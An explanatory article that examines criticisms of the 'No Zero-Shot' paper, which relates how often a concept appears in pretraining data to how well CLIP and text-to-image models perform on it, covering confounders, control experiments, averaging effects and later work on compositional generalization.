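# Criticisms of Vishaal Udandarao's "No 'Zero-Shot'" argument about training-data frequency, and the limits of its scope

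## What did Udandarao and his co-authors measure, and what did they conclude?

Many AI models that recognize or generate images learn from millions of captioned pictures collected from the web. Researchers often describe these models' results as "zero-shot", which suggests that the models succeed on things they had no training examples of. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) estimated how often each of about 4,000 concepts, such as "goldfish" or "hat", occurs in the training data, and compared the counts with how well models perform on the same concepts. Performance rose with the logarithm of the count. They concluded that the results the field had been reporting were not zero-shot generalization. The paper came out in April 2024 and appeared that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Objections mostly concern whether the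 correlation is causal and how far the result applies beyond the models in the study.

Vishaal Udandarao is a doctoral researcher jointly at the University of Tübingen and the University of Cambridge. On his homepage, he says his main interest is curating training data for models that combine images with text. He and Ameya Prabhu, a postdoctoral researcher in the same Tübingen laboratory, are joint first authors of the paper.

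### The models, and two meanings of "zero-shot"

Pretraining is the first, large-scale stage of a model's training, using data that developers collect mostly from the web. The paper studies two kinds of pretrained model.

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, matches images with captions. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Pretraining adjusts both networks so that an image's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. CLIP can then classify images with no further training. A user writes out the class names, the text network converts each one, and CLIP picks the name whose numbers are closest to the image's. The same comparison works for retrieval, which means finding the right image for a caption or the right caption for an image.

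A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. Stable Diffusion is the best-known example in the study. Image generators like it use CLIP's shared representation of images and text to connect the prompt with the picture, according to *CLIP*, a course page from Ontario Tech University.

"Zero-shot" has a strict sense and a loose one, and much of the dispute depends on the difference. In the strict sense, none of the test classes occur in training. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, set out this requirement for image classification, where a system might have to recognize an animal from a list of its attributes, having had no pictures of it in training. They also counted it as a violation to extract image features with a network that had already trained on the test classes, because extracting features is part of the training procedure.

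The loose sense of "zero-shot" began with CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced the model in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They acknowledged that the term usually refers to unseen categories of object, but said they were using it "in a broader sense", for unseen datasets. In this sense, CLIP is zero-shot on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of object, as long as nobody trained it for ImageNet. Its pretraining data may still contain captioned images of objects in those classes, such as goldfish.

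It was hard to say how many goldfish the training data contained, because the data were, in the words of OpenAI's *CLIP* page, "unfiltered, highly varied, and highly noisy". In the slides for their NeurIPS talk, which has the same title as the paper, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues show the shift from small training sets with known contents to web-scale ones, and caption the last stage "We have no idea what's in here anymore!" They responded by examining the data.

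### Counting a concept

To decide which concepts to count, Udandarao and his co-authors extracted the concepts that each of 27 test sets requires: 17 sets for classification, two for retrieval and eight for image generation. For classification, a concept is a class name, usually an object ("tench", a freshwater fish) but sometimes a scene ("abbey") or an activity ("brushing teeth"). For retrieval and generation, the concepts are the nouns in the test captions and prompts, so "A man is wearing a hat" yields "man" and "hat". After they dropped ambiguous or irrelevant concepts that occur in fewer than five test examples, 4,029 remained.

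Take "pasture land", a class in a test set of satellite photographs. Its count in a pretraining dataset comes about as follows.

1. Software reduces the words in every caption to their dictionary forms and builds an index from each word to the captions that contain it. The index holds single words only. For "pasture land", the program therefore looks up "pasture" and "land" separately and keeps the captions that appear on both lists.
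2. RAM++, an image-tagging model, examines every picture and estimates the probability that it shows pasture land. To help it, the authors supplied a description written by GPT-4, which mentions open land covered with grass or clover and suitable for grazing. A picture counts if the probability reaches 0.7.
3. The program intersects the two results. If 900 captions contain both words, 1,200 pictures carry the tag, and 400 image-caption pairs are on both lists, the concept frequency of "pasture land" is 400. (These three numbers are invented.)

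The authors tried three thresholds and chose the highest, 0.7, because they preferred missing some genuine pictures to counting wrong ones. They also found significant positive correlations at the two lower thresholds.

Udandarao and colleagues counted a concept only when it appeared in both an image and its caption, because web captions often have little to do with the picture. They called a pair misaligned if the concepts found in its image and caption did not overlap. About 5% of pairs in LAION-400M and 36% in YFCC-15M, two of the datasets in the study, were misaligned by this measure. When they checked 200 random pairs from each dataset by hand, they got 7% and 40.5%, close enough to suggest that the automatic procedure was detecting real misalignment. They also repeated the main analysis with caption counts alone and with image counts alone, and the relationship between concept frequency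 and performance held both times.

### Which models, and how the authors scored them

The study covers ten CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. The CLIP models have several architectures, and each was trained on one of four datasets: CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M or LAION-400M. The number in each name is the approximate size in millions of image-caption pairs, so the largest dataset is more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. The datasets also differ in how their makers gathered and cleaned them. CC-3M, for instance, contains no proper names, while LAION-400M uses the often careless descriptions people attach to images on web pages as captions. The text-to-image models, which have 0.4 to 4.3 billion parameters, were pretrained on a fifth dataset, LAION-Aesthetics.

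For classification, the score is accuracy. For retrieval, the main plots show how often the right item is among the top ten results. Image generation is harder to grade, and the main plots for it use an automatic estimate of how attractive the pictures look. The authors report similar trends for automatic scores of how well a picture matches its prompt.

Existing human ratings of the generated images showed a less consistent pattern, so Udandarao and his co-authors ran a small study of their own. They used Stable Diffusion to generate headshots of 360 named people, chosen to cover a range of frequencies in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics. Six volunteers compared the headshots with reference photographs and judged whether each one accurately depicted the person. The score again rose with the logarithm of frequency. Unlike a score for attractiveness, this study measured whether the model produced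 what the prompt requested.

To draw the plots, Udandarao and his co-authors grouped concepts of similar frequency and averaged performance within each group. They left out concepts with a count of zero because the counting method might have missed them, but showed in an appendix that the trend remains when those concepts are included.

### The log-linear trend

All 16 of the main plots show what Udandarao and colleagues describe as a log-linear relationship. In symbols:

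performance = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(frequency)

Here *a* is the performance the line gives for a concept with one example, and *b* is the number of points gained with each tenfold increase in frequency. Both vary by model and test.

Suppose *a* is 20 and *b* is 10. A concept with 10 examples then has 30% accuracy, one with 100 has 40%, one with 1,000 has 50%, and one with 10,000 has 60%. Going from 30% to 40% corresponds to 90 more examples, while going from 50% to 60% corresponds to 9,000 more. In general, a gain of *g* points corresponds to multiplying the frequency by 10^(*g*/*b*), so equal gains in performance correspond to equal multiplications of the data. This is the "exponential" in the paper's title. A value of 10 for *b* is plausible, since one of the CLIP models trained on CC-12M gained a little under ten points on average for each tenfold increase in frequency. The line can only describe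 a limited range because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

In some of the plots, performance dips slightly for the most frequent concepts. The authors suspect this is because very common words are often ambiguous ("watch", "bear", "fly") or very broad ("dog", where the test also has classes for particular breeds). Otherwise the pattern holds whether the class name stands alone or inside a phrase such as "A photo of a goldfish". It also appears in CyCLIP and SLIP, two variants of CLIP whose designers changed the training objective to improve generalization.

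### From the trend to the conclusion

The paper does not set out its argument in numbered steps, but a fair reconstruction has six.

1. A model's performance on a concept rises with the logarithm of the concept's frequency, across models, tasks and datasets. This is a measurement.
2. The trend survives two control experiments, one without the pretraining images most similar to the test images and one with entirely synthetic pretraining data. This is a measurement too, although treating it as proof against other explanations is an interpretation.
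3. Concepts in web data have a long tail: a few occur very often and most occur rarely. This is a measurement.
4. Models do worse on rare concepts, including those in "Let It Wag!", a new test that the authors built from 290 of them. This is a measurement.
5. The models' impressive results are therefore largely due to the presence of the test concepts in their pretraining data. This is an interpretation.
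6. Those results therefore do not amount to zero-shot generalization, and models need exponentially more data on a concept to improve linearly on it. This is an interpretation.

In every dataset, over two-thirds of the concepts occur at almost negligible frequencies relative to the dataset's size. Although the datasets differ in size and collection method, the same concepts tend to be common or rare in each, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. If the log-linear trend holds as datasets grow, then gathering more of the web is a poor way to teach a model about rare concepts. They would stay rare relative to everything else, and each further gain in performance would require multiplying the amount of data again.

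The plots compare different concepts, such as "tench" and "goldfish", within one finished model. They don't show how accuracy on a single concept changes when someone adds pictures of it and retrains the model. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that a model needs ten times as many pictures of tench to gain the next few points, or that the models succeed because the test concepts appear in their training data.

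The conclusion about "zero-shot" depends instead on the strict sense of the term. Udandarao and his co-authors define zero-shot generalization at the outset as applying learned knowledge to concepts "not seen during training". By that definition, finding many of the test concepts in the pretraining data is enough to show that tests on those concepts are not zero-shot, whatever the shape of the curve. The tests are still zero-shot in the loose sense, since nobody trained the models for those particular tests.

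Udandarao and his co-authors state their findings more strongly in some places than in others. In the body of the paper, they call frequency "a strong predictor" of performance, but in the subtitle they write that it "determines" performance. Their slides give the main result as "Frequency determines Performance, log-linearly!" and also include the līne "To linearly improve performance, we have to scale up data exponentially!" In the paper's introduction, they describe the results as "suggesting significant sample inefficiency", meaning that the models learn little from each example. In the summary on his homepage, Udandarao describes the results as "highlighting extreme sample inefficiency".

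Udandarao and his co-authors concluded that the key to zero-shot generalization "remains to be found", but they did not reject pretraining on web data. They suggested exploring several approaches, including synthetic examples of rare concepts, a better order of training examples, and systems that retrieve descriptions of rare concepts when needed. The slides describe the long tail as a fact about the web with which it is "best to make peace", and present better data selection as a promising way forward.

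## Does the correlation show that frequency causes performance?

A shorter version of the study, covering only CLIP, appeared at a workshop of ICLR 2024, another machine-learning conference. Its title, *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), was more cautious than the full paper's, which says that frequency "determines" performance. Prediction only requires the two to be correlated. For example, if tench is rarer than goldfish in the training data, accuracy on tench is likely to be lower. "Determines" implies that adding pictures of tench, and changing nothing else, would raise accuracy on tench.

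In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment that would settle this kind of question. They wanted to know how many pictures of a person or an art style an image generator needs before it can imitate them. Ideally, a researcher would start with a large dataset that has no pictures of the concept, make copies of it with different numbers of pictures added, and train a separate model on each copy. They estimate this would cost about $10 million for one concept with 100,000 available pictures. Udandarao and colleagues had 4,029 concepts, so they compared different concepts within finished models. Any other difference between common and rare concepts could therefore be contributing to the trend.

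### What else differs between common and rare concepts?

One possible confounder, meaning a third factor that affects both frequency and performance, is how narrow a test's categories are. The rare concepts in "Let It Wag!" include Cassin's finch, the prairie warbler and the MD-11 airliner, while the most frequent concepts include "chair", "laptop" and "cake". A model might do badly on Cassin's finch because the bird looks like other finches, however many pictures of it the training data contain.

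Some categories are also harder than others for reasons that more data cannot fix. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suggest in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that this is one cause of CLIP's uneven results on ImageNet. They point out that ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and that some errors from confusing such classes would remain no matter how much training data a model had.

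The classification results also combine 17 test sets that give the model different numbers of options. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including everyday words such as "dog" and "truck", so a random guess is right 10% of the time. FGVC-Aircraft has 100 classes, each an aircraft model, so a random guess is right 1% of the time. Common words would therefore tend to score higher than aircraft models even if CLIP had learned both equally well.

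Caption quality could matter too, if people describe popular things more fully or accurately than obscure ones. Counting only pairs where the concept appears in both the image and the caption removes some bad captions, but a caption can name the right object and say little else about it.

Extra examples probably have some effect on performance, but it is unclear how much of the slope is due to frequency itself and how much to factors correlated with it.

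### The two control experiments

Udandarao and colleagues tested one confounder, the similarity between training and test images. A dataset with more pictures of goldfish is more likely to include some that closely resemble the goldfish in the test, so the trend might reflect close matches rather than frequency itself. They used LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates and near-duplicates. Following a method from Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues, they removed the 50 million images most similar to test images and evaluated a CLIP model trained on the other 150 million. Performance fell substantially, but the log-linear trend remained.

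So the closest matches can't be the whole explanation. But the control is narrower than the paper's main text suggests. The main text describes removing the images most similar to the test sets, while the appendix describes ranking images by their similarity to the validation images of ImageNet, which is only one of the tests. Close matches to pictures in the bird or aircraft tests could have stayed in the data unless they also resembled something in ImageNet. Removing the closest matches also doesn't make the remaining similarity equal across concepts. A concept with 100,000 remaining pictures will probably still have better matches than a concept with 50.

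If performance rises ten points with each tenfold increase in a concept's count, deleting a quarter of every concept's pictures would lower it by only about 1.2 points. A substantial fall therefore suggests that it matters which pictures a model sees, as well as how many. The comparison is rough, because the deletions targeted pictures that resemble ImageNet and must have cut some concepts much more than others.

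For its second control, "No 'Zero-Shot'" used SynthCI-30M, a dataset of 30 million artificial images with artificial captions, designed to have a different mix of concepts from the web's. The log-linear trend appeared there too, so it is unlikely to result from a quirk of web pages, such as careless captions for obscure things.

But concepts keep many of their other properties in a synthetic dataset. A wormsnake, for example, still looks like other snakes. Artificial pictures of it may also be poor, since Udandarao and colleagues found that image generators often draw rare concepts wrongly. Their results hint that difficulty plays a part. The SynthCI-30M model scored 30.7% on ImageNet and 9.2% on "Let It Wag!", a test of 290 concepts chosen for their rarity in LAION-400M. A model with the same architecture, trained on CC-12M, scored 37.4% and 11.5%. Both models scored about 70% lower on "Let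 It Wag!" than on ImageNet, despite the different mix of concepts in their training data. This counts against frequency as the explanation only if the 290 concepts are less rare in SynthCI-30M than in CC-12M.

Neither control varies one concept's frequency while holding the rest fixed. The first deletes images of many concepts at once, and the second replaces the whole dataset. A stronger synthetic experiment would assign frequencies at random, so the wormsnake might get ten images or 10,000. Difficult concepts would then be as likely to be common as rare, so difficulty could not explain a trend across many concepts.

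### Could the counting method produce the trend?

Random counting errors would usually weaken a real correlation rather than create a false one. Errors that favor easily recognized concepts are more worrying, because they could give a concept both a high count and a high accuracy without one causing the other. RAM++, the model that tags the pictures, could make such errors because it is itself a neural network trained on images and text, so the same concepts may be easy for both it and CLIP to recognize.

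Trying three tagging thresholds (0.5, 0.6 and 0.7) does not address this problem, because all three sets of counts came from the same tagger. The paper's caption-only counts address it better, since the trend persists without the tagger.

Counts based on captions also contain errors. Verma and colleagues found that, on average, only 60% of images whose captions named a person or art style showed that person or style. But these errors have a different origin from the tagger's, and the trend appears with either kind of count, so it is hard to attribute the trend to miscounting alone.

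Defining a concept is a harder problem. Udandarao and colleagues attribute the dip in accuracy among the most frequent concepts to ambiguous and broad names. They support this with a plot of 95% confidence intervals, which are wider at high frequencies than at moderate ones.

Ambiguous and broad names could plausibly explain the dip in accuracy among very frequent concepts, but the wide intervals there are weak evidence for this. Few concepts are very frequent, and averages of small groups have wide intervals whatever the groups contain. A more direct test would be to remove the ambiguous and broad names and see whether the dip disappears. The explanation also makes it harder to show that frequency causes performance. If "dog" does worse than its count would suggest because the category is broad, then breadth affects accuracy too, and broad words tend to be frequent.

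A later version of "No 'Zero-Shot'" adds the analysis of the dips, the confidence intervals, the hand check of misaligned pairs, and the tests on CyCLIP and SLIP. These checks make it more credible that the trend is real, but they don't vary any concept's frequency. Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge in the same version that their analysis "lacks a detailed theoretical framework explaining why such a trend exists".

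### Averages make the trend look tidier

Each point in the main plots is an average over a band of concepts with similar frequency. "No 'Zero-Shot'" uses averages to make the plots easier to read, as earlier studies of language models had done, and leaves out bands with very few concepts. It then calculates a correlation for each line. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The classification plots include values of 0.99 for a model trained on LAION-400M and 0.83 for one trained on CC-12M. These values measure how well frequency predicts the average of a band, which is much easier than predicting accuracy on one concept.

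An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that differences in frequency typically move a concept's accuracy 6 points above or below the mean, while everything else about the concept moves it by 25 points. (Both numbers are standard deviations, and the two influences are unrelated.) The correlation between log frequency and accuracy for single concepts is then

6 / √(6² + 25²) ≈ 0.23

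Now average the concepts in groups of 100 with nearly the same frequency. The other influences partly cancel out, and their typical size falls from 25 points to 25/√100 = 2.5. The correlation becomes

6 / √(6² + 2.5²) ≈ 0.92

Both calculations use the same model and concepts, but frequency accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy in the first and about 85% of the variation in the averages in the second.

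Averaging is a legitimate way to estimate a trend, and in this example it leaves the slope unchanged. But it hides how poorly frequency might predict performance on any particular concept. It also doesn't remove confounding. The invented influences cancel out only because they are unrelated to frequency. If rare concepts are harder on average, their band will have lower average performance no matter how many concepts it contains.

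Wen and colleagues compared each ImageNet class's rank by frequency with its rank by accuracy in 41 public CLIP models, trained on between 12 million and 2.5 billion image-text pairs. The correlation was weak, and weaker still for models with more training data. Rare classes did have lower average accuracy, but accuracy varied widely among classes of similar frequency. Among classes that matched only one to five captions in YFCC-15M, it ranged from 0% to 100%.

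These results are compatible with the log-linear plots, because frequency can visibly affect averages and still predict little about a single class. The two analyses also differ in that Wen and his co-authors used only ImageNet, so every class competed with the same 999 others. This removes the differences between tests that could inflate a correlation. But they counted classes from captions alone, and noise in those counts would weaken the correlation. They also found that frequency mattered more on some other tests, including distinguishing similar birds or flowers and classifying satellite images.

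### The evidence for image generators

The case is weaker for text-to-image models. The main plots show how attractive the images are, so an attractive picture of the wrong bird can score well. The automatic scores for how well an image matches its prompt come from CLIP, which does worse on rare concepts, as "No 'Zero-Shot'" shows. A low score for a rare bird might mean that the generator drew it badly, or that CLIP failed to recognize a good drawing.

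Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge that the trend is weaker for these models and attribute this to the high frequency of the concepts in the prompts. The existing human ratings from the HEIM benchmark were too inconsistent to show whether the automatic scores were misleading.

"No 'Zero-Shot'" therefore depends more on its study of 360 named people. This study has an advantage over the other comparisons because every concept is a human face, so differences between kinds of things, such as finches and furniture, can't explain the result. But it used only one model, Stable Diffusion v1.4, and six raters, who each judged 72 pictures. Three people rated each picture in a tenth of the set, and one person rated each of the others. Raters answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no", scored as 1, 0.5 and 0.

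Fame could also affect the ratings independently of frequency. Raters had reference photographs, but they may already have known what the celebrities looked like and so accepted a loose likeness more readily than they would for a stranger. The training data probably also contains better and more varied photographs of celebrities.

"No 'Zero-Shot'" includes one further comparison, which uses neither CLIP nor human judgment. Udandarao and his colleagues generated pictures of 25 very frequent and 25 very rare concepts, then used DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, to find the real photograph most similar to each picture. That photograph showed the right concept 8 to 13 percentage points more often for frequent concepts than for rare ones, depending on the generator. This is better evidence that generators draw rare things less accurately, although rare species may also be harder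 for DINOv2 to tell apart.

### Studies that estimate or test the effect

Verma and colleagues tried to estimate a causal effect without the expense of the ideal experiment. They assembled four sets of 400 concepts (celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles) and generated 1,000 pictures of each concept with versions of Stable Diffusion. They counted each concept's training images by finding captions that named it and using a recognition model to discard pictures that didn't show it. They then measured how closely the generated pictures resembled the training pictures, and used an algorithm to find the frequency at which the resemblance changed. This threshold was between 200 and 600 images, depending on the model and the kind of concept.

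"How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?" compares faces with faces and styles with styles, which removes some of the confounders that affect a comparison across 4,029 varied concepts. But its causal interpretation still depends on two assumptions. The first is that different people's faces are interchangeable, so that the result for a person with 300 pictures shows what the result for another person would have been with 300 pictures. The paper tests this assumption and finds that it holds. The second is that nothing confounds the relationship between the number of images and the quality of imitation, which is the same assumption that critics of the log-linear trend dispute. The paper says that its assumptions may not hold in general.

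Wen and colleagues went further and trained new models on altered data, in about 400 training runs across their study. Three of their comparisons bear on frequency:

- They took random fractions of a set of 3.26 million web images, down to one thirty-second of the total. ImageNet accuracy rose with the amount of data. Random sampling changes the count of every class by about the same factor, so this shows that more data helps, without separating the effect of a class's own pictures from that of all the others.
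- They built training sets of equal size from the same web source, but gave one of them the less uneven class frequencies of another dataset. Models trained on the more uneven sets were more biased by class frequency. Here the researchers changed the frequencies themselves, so the result is evidence of a causal effect.
- They cut rare classes in a set of about 450,000 captioned images to a single example each, or to none. CLIP models trained from scratch on this set failed on those classes.

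The last result comes closest to the ideal experiment, and it supports the view that frequency matters. But when the researchers replaced the untrained text network with a frozen one from OpenAI's CLIP, the new model did much better on the classes with one example or none. That network had probably learned about those classes from OpenAI's much larger dataset, so the improvement probably still depended on earlier exposure. Even so, it shows that a model's ability to recognize a class doesn't depend only on pictures of that class in the current training set.

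The same study shows that the effect of frequency depends on how a model learns. Fuller captions raised CLIP's accuracy and weakened the link between a class's frequency and its accuracy. The number of classes competing at each training step also mattered. A conventional classifier chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes at every step, while CLIP compares only the captions in the current batch, which covered about 600 classes in a batch of 1,024 pairs. When the researchers made a conventional classifier choose among a smaller random selection of classes, it became much less biased toward common classes, although its training images had not changed. They suggest that the smaller selection reduces the competition rare classes face from the most common ones.

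Frequency therefore affects performance in at least some image-text training, but these experiments don't show that adding pictures would improve performance by as much as the slope of the log-linear plots implies. The effect of adding pictures also depends on the captions and the training method, so it is too strong to say that frequency "determines" performance.

The choice of test may also matter. *Concept Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes using information about concepts to select data during training instead of discarding data beforehand, partly because the best mix of concepts may differ between tests. If so, the benefit of adding pictures of tench depends partly on what else the model has to recognize.

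## Can models handle concepts, combinations and styles that they have not seen?

Strict zero-shot generalization means recognizing things absent from the training data. "No 'Zero-Shot'" comes closest to measuring this in an appendix, which gives average classification accuracy for concepts in each frequency band, including those with a count of zero. Results for six of the ten CLIP models are below. The codes after the dataset names give the design of the network that processes images, and ViT-L-14 is the largest of the three designs.

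| Training data and image network | Count of 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, RN50 | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| CC-3M, ViT-B-16 | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M, ViT-B-16 | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B-16 | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B-16 | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
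| LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

### Concepts with a count of zero

Udandarao and colleagues write in the table's caption that accuracy on concepts with a count of zero is "significantly lower" than on the others. It is lower for all seven models trained on the smaller datasets. The small CC-3M model, for example, scores 5.1% on zero-count concepts and 13.9% on concepts with one to ten examples. But two of the three LAION-400M models did slightly better on zero-count concepts than on those with one to ten examples, and the third did almost equally well on both. The largest LAION-400M model scores 60.4% on zero-count concepts and 58.9% on those with one to ten examples.

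One explanation is that knowledge carries over from other concepts. A model that has learned what grebes look like, and what "red" and "neck" mean, might recognize a red-necked grebe from its name alone. A model trained on 400 million pairs has far more of this related knowledge than one trained on three million. If this explanation is right, the LAION-400M models generalize zero-shot in the strict sense, and the paper's conclusion is wrong about them.

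The other explanation is that the counting method missed examples, since it requires a caption to contain every word of the concept's name. One class in the car test is "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan", so a photograph captioned "my old Volvo 240" would not count. One of the aircraft classes is "707320", which most people would write as 707-320. The red-necked grebe is in "Let It Wag!" with a count of zero, although the same appendix says that the authors removed zero-count concepts from that test. It is a widespread water bird, so the 400 million web images probably include at least one captioned photograph of it.

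Missed examples would also explain why the datasets differ. Many concepts really are absent from CC-3M, so its zero-count group probably consists mostly of unseen concepts. Few concepts can be absent from LAION-400M, so its zero-count group may consist largely of concepts with awkward names and many pictures that the count missed. This seems the more likely explanation for the 60.4%, though searching LAION-400M by hand for a sample of these concepts would be a better test.

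The risk of missed examples is also why Udandarao and colleagues left zero counts out of their main plots. The same risk makes those counts too unreliable to show what models can do with unseen concepts.

### The same count in different training data

The table also supports a stronger objection to the word "determines", one that doesn't depend on the zeros. For concepts with one to ten counted examples, ViT-B-16 scores 12.0% after training on CC-3M and 52.1% after training on LAION-400M. The architecture and the range of counts are the same, but accuracy differs by 40 points. The LAION-400M model even does better on these rare concepts than the CC-3M model does on concepts with 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

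The slopes differ too. There are three tenfold steps from the 1–10 band to the 1,000–10,000 band, so the average gain per step is

CC-3M: (39.2 − 12.0) / 3 ≈ 9.1 points

LAION-400M: (70.7 − 52.1) / 3 ≈ 6.2 points

At 9.1 points per step, a 40-point gain would correspond to about 25,000 times as many examples of a concept. Switching to LAION-400M is associated with the same gain, with about 130 times as much total data but roughly the same number of counted examples of the concept. Dataset size isn't the only thing that matters, either. CC-12M and YFCC-15M are similar in size, and ViT-B-16 starts at about 25% with both, but it gains 10.5 points per step with CC-12M and only 7.0 with YFCC-15M.

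None of this contradicts the log-linear trend, which describes concepts within one model and allows each model its own starting level and slope. But it means that predicting how well a model will do on a concept requires knowing more about the training than the concept's count. It also suggests that training on more or better data about everything else could also improve performance on rare concepts.

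The comparison is imperfect because each band holds different concepts in each dataset. A concept with five examples in CC-3M might have several hundred in LAION-400M and so move to a higher band. The concepts left in LAION-400M's lowest band are rare even among 400 million pairs. They are probably harder than average, which would make the comparison understate the larger dataset's advantage. But if many of them have uncounted examples, the comparison would overstate it. A cleaner comparison would use only concepts with similar counts in both datasets. Udandarao and colleagues have released their counts and results for each concept, so other researchers could do this.

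### Combinations of familiar things

Udandarao and colleagues concede in their appendix on limitations that they analyze concepts only "in isolation". They note that "zero-shot generalization" often refers instead to the ability to understand new combinations of familiar concepts, which researchers call compositional generalization.

Counts of single concepts can't show whether a model can handle new combinations of them. Suppose a training set has 50,000 pictures of goldfish and two million of hats, but none of a goldfish wearing a hat. Given the caption "a goldfish wearing a hat", one model finds the right picture and another fails. The first has handled a combination it never saw, but the paper's method would record only a success on an example with two common concepts. The counts are the same for both models, so they can't explain the difference.

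Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), three of whose five members also worked on "No 'Zero-Shot'", adapted the counting method to test new combinations in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. From two standard retrieval tests, they selected the examples whose objects had each occurred in a model's training data, but never all together. When CLIP had to find an image for a caption, 17–44% of the examples were such combinations, and CLIP did about as well on them as on familiar ones. It did slightly worse on new combinations when it had to find a caption for an image.

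Wiedemer and colleagues could also predict success on new combinations from how often the separate objects occurred. For each example, they took the geometric mean of the frequencies. If one object has 10 training examples and another has 1,000, this is √(10 × 1,000) = 100, while the ordinary average is 505. The geometric mean gives more weight to the rare object, and they conclude that rare objects are what limits CLIP on new combinations. Their study therefore supports the claim about frequency but counts against any suggestion that CLIP can't generalize at all.

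However, some of the combinations may not have been new. If a picture contains four objects, the model could have seen any three of them together. The method is also more likely to miss examples of combinations than of single objects. If it detects each object in 70% of the examples that contain it, and the misses are independent, it would detect all four objects in only 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of the examples that contain them all. In a retrieval test, the model may also be able to find a picture of a dog and a frisbee by recognizing each one separately.

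Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, got a less favorable result by asking how often two things appear together compared with chance. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) · *p*(*b*)) ]

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that a caption contains word *a*, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that it contains both *a* and *b*. For example, "dog" might appear in 10,000 of a million captions and "ball" in 5,000. If the words were unrelated, about 50 captions would contain both. If 500 do, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is positive. If only five do, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is negative, although both words are common.

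The researchers kept only words that occur in more than 10,000 LAION-400M captions, then generated 200,000 images that each paired an ImageNet object with something else. CLIP had to name the ImageNet object. Its accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. A larger model reduced the gap only from 14.8 points to 13.4.

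An image generator might draw unusual pairs badly, which would make CLIP look worse than it is. Qu and Xie therefore also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The gap was still 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75. Further training on photographs edited this way cut the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs but made little difference on the fully generated images.

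CLIP recognizes a common object less reliably when it appears in an unusual pairing, so the object's own frequency can't fully explain accuracy. But the result also extends the original paper's broader point from single concepts to pairs, because accuracy still follows the statistics of the training data.

The difference in tasks may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. In retrieval, each object in a caption helps to identify the right picture, whereas in Qu and Xie's tests the second object is a distraction and may make CLIP favor classes that usually appear with it. CLIP also stays far above chance on the least familiar pairs. Qu and Xie describe the 14-point gap as 30% in relative terms, which implies accuracy of roughly 47% on the most familiar pairs and 33% on the least familiar, compared with 0.1% for guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

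### Knowing what goes with what

Combinations are harder when a model must match attributes to objects, an ability researchers call binding. "A red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" mention the same colors and shapes, so a model that only recognizes which ones are present can't tell them apart.

Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, tested nine CLIP models on artificial data. Accuracy fell steadily from pairings the models had seen to pairings they had not. They also found a flaw in a popular benchmark in which a model must choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. In COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs that they used as a stand-in for the models' training data, the pairings in the correct captions appeared 79.8% of the time, against 41.8% for the swapped ones. A model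 could therefore score well by choosing the caption with the more familiar pairings. This supports the suspicion behind "No 'Zero-Shot'" that benchmarks credit models with generalizing when they have seen the answer.

The failure doesn't seem to be built into this type of model, though. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, trained small two-network models, like CLIP, on artificial scenes of up to two objects. Every object in the test scenes had a combination of attributes that was absent from training. In the largest experiment, with 125,000 possible objects, models trained on 30% of them did worse than chance at binding, while models trained on 40% were almost perfect. So the models could learn a general rule, but only after seeing about 50,000 different objects. Most of these scenes were sequences of symbols, and web photographs don't cover possible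 combinations nearly as evenly.

### Variety or quantity?

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) compared the effects of adding more training examples and adding more varied ones. They trained image classifiers on simple pictures that varied in two labeled attributes, such as color and shape. They controlled how many of the possible combinations appeared in training and tested the models on the rest. Even with up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy was 60–80% lower on unseen combinations than on seen ones. When training covered more than three-quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest passed 90% on most of the datasets.

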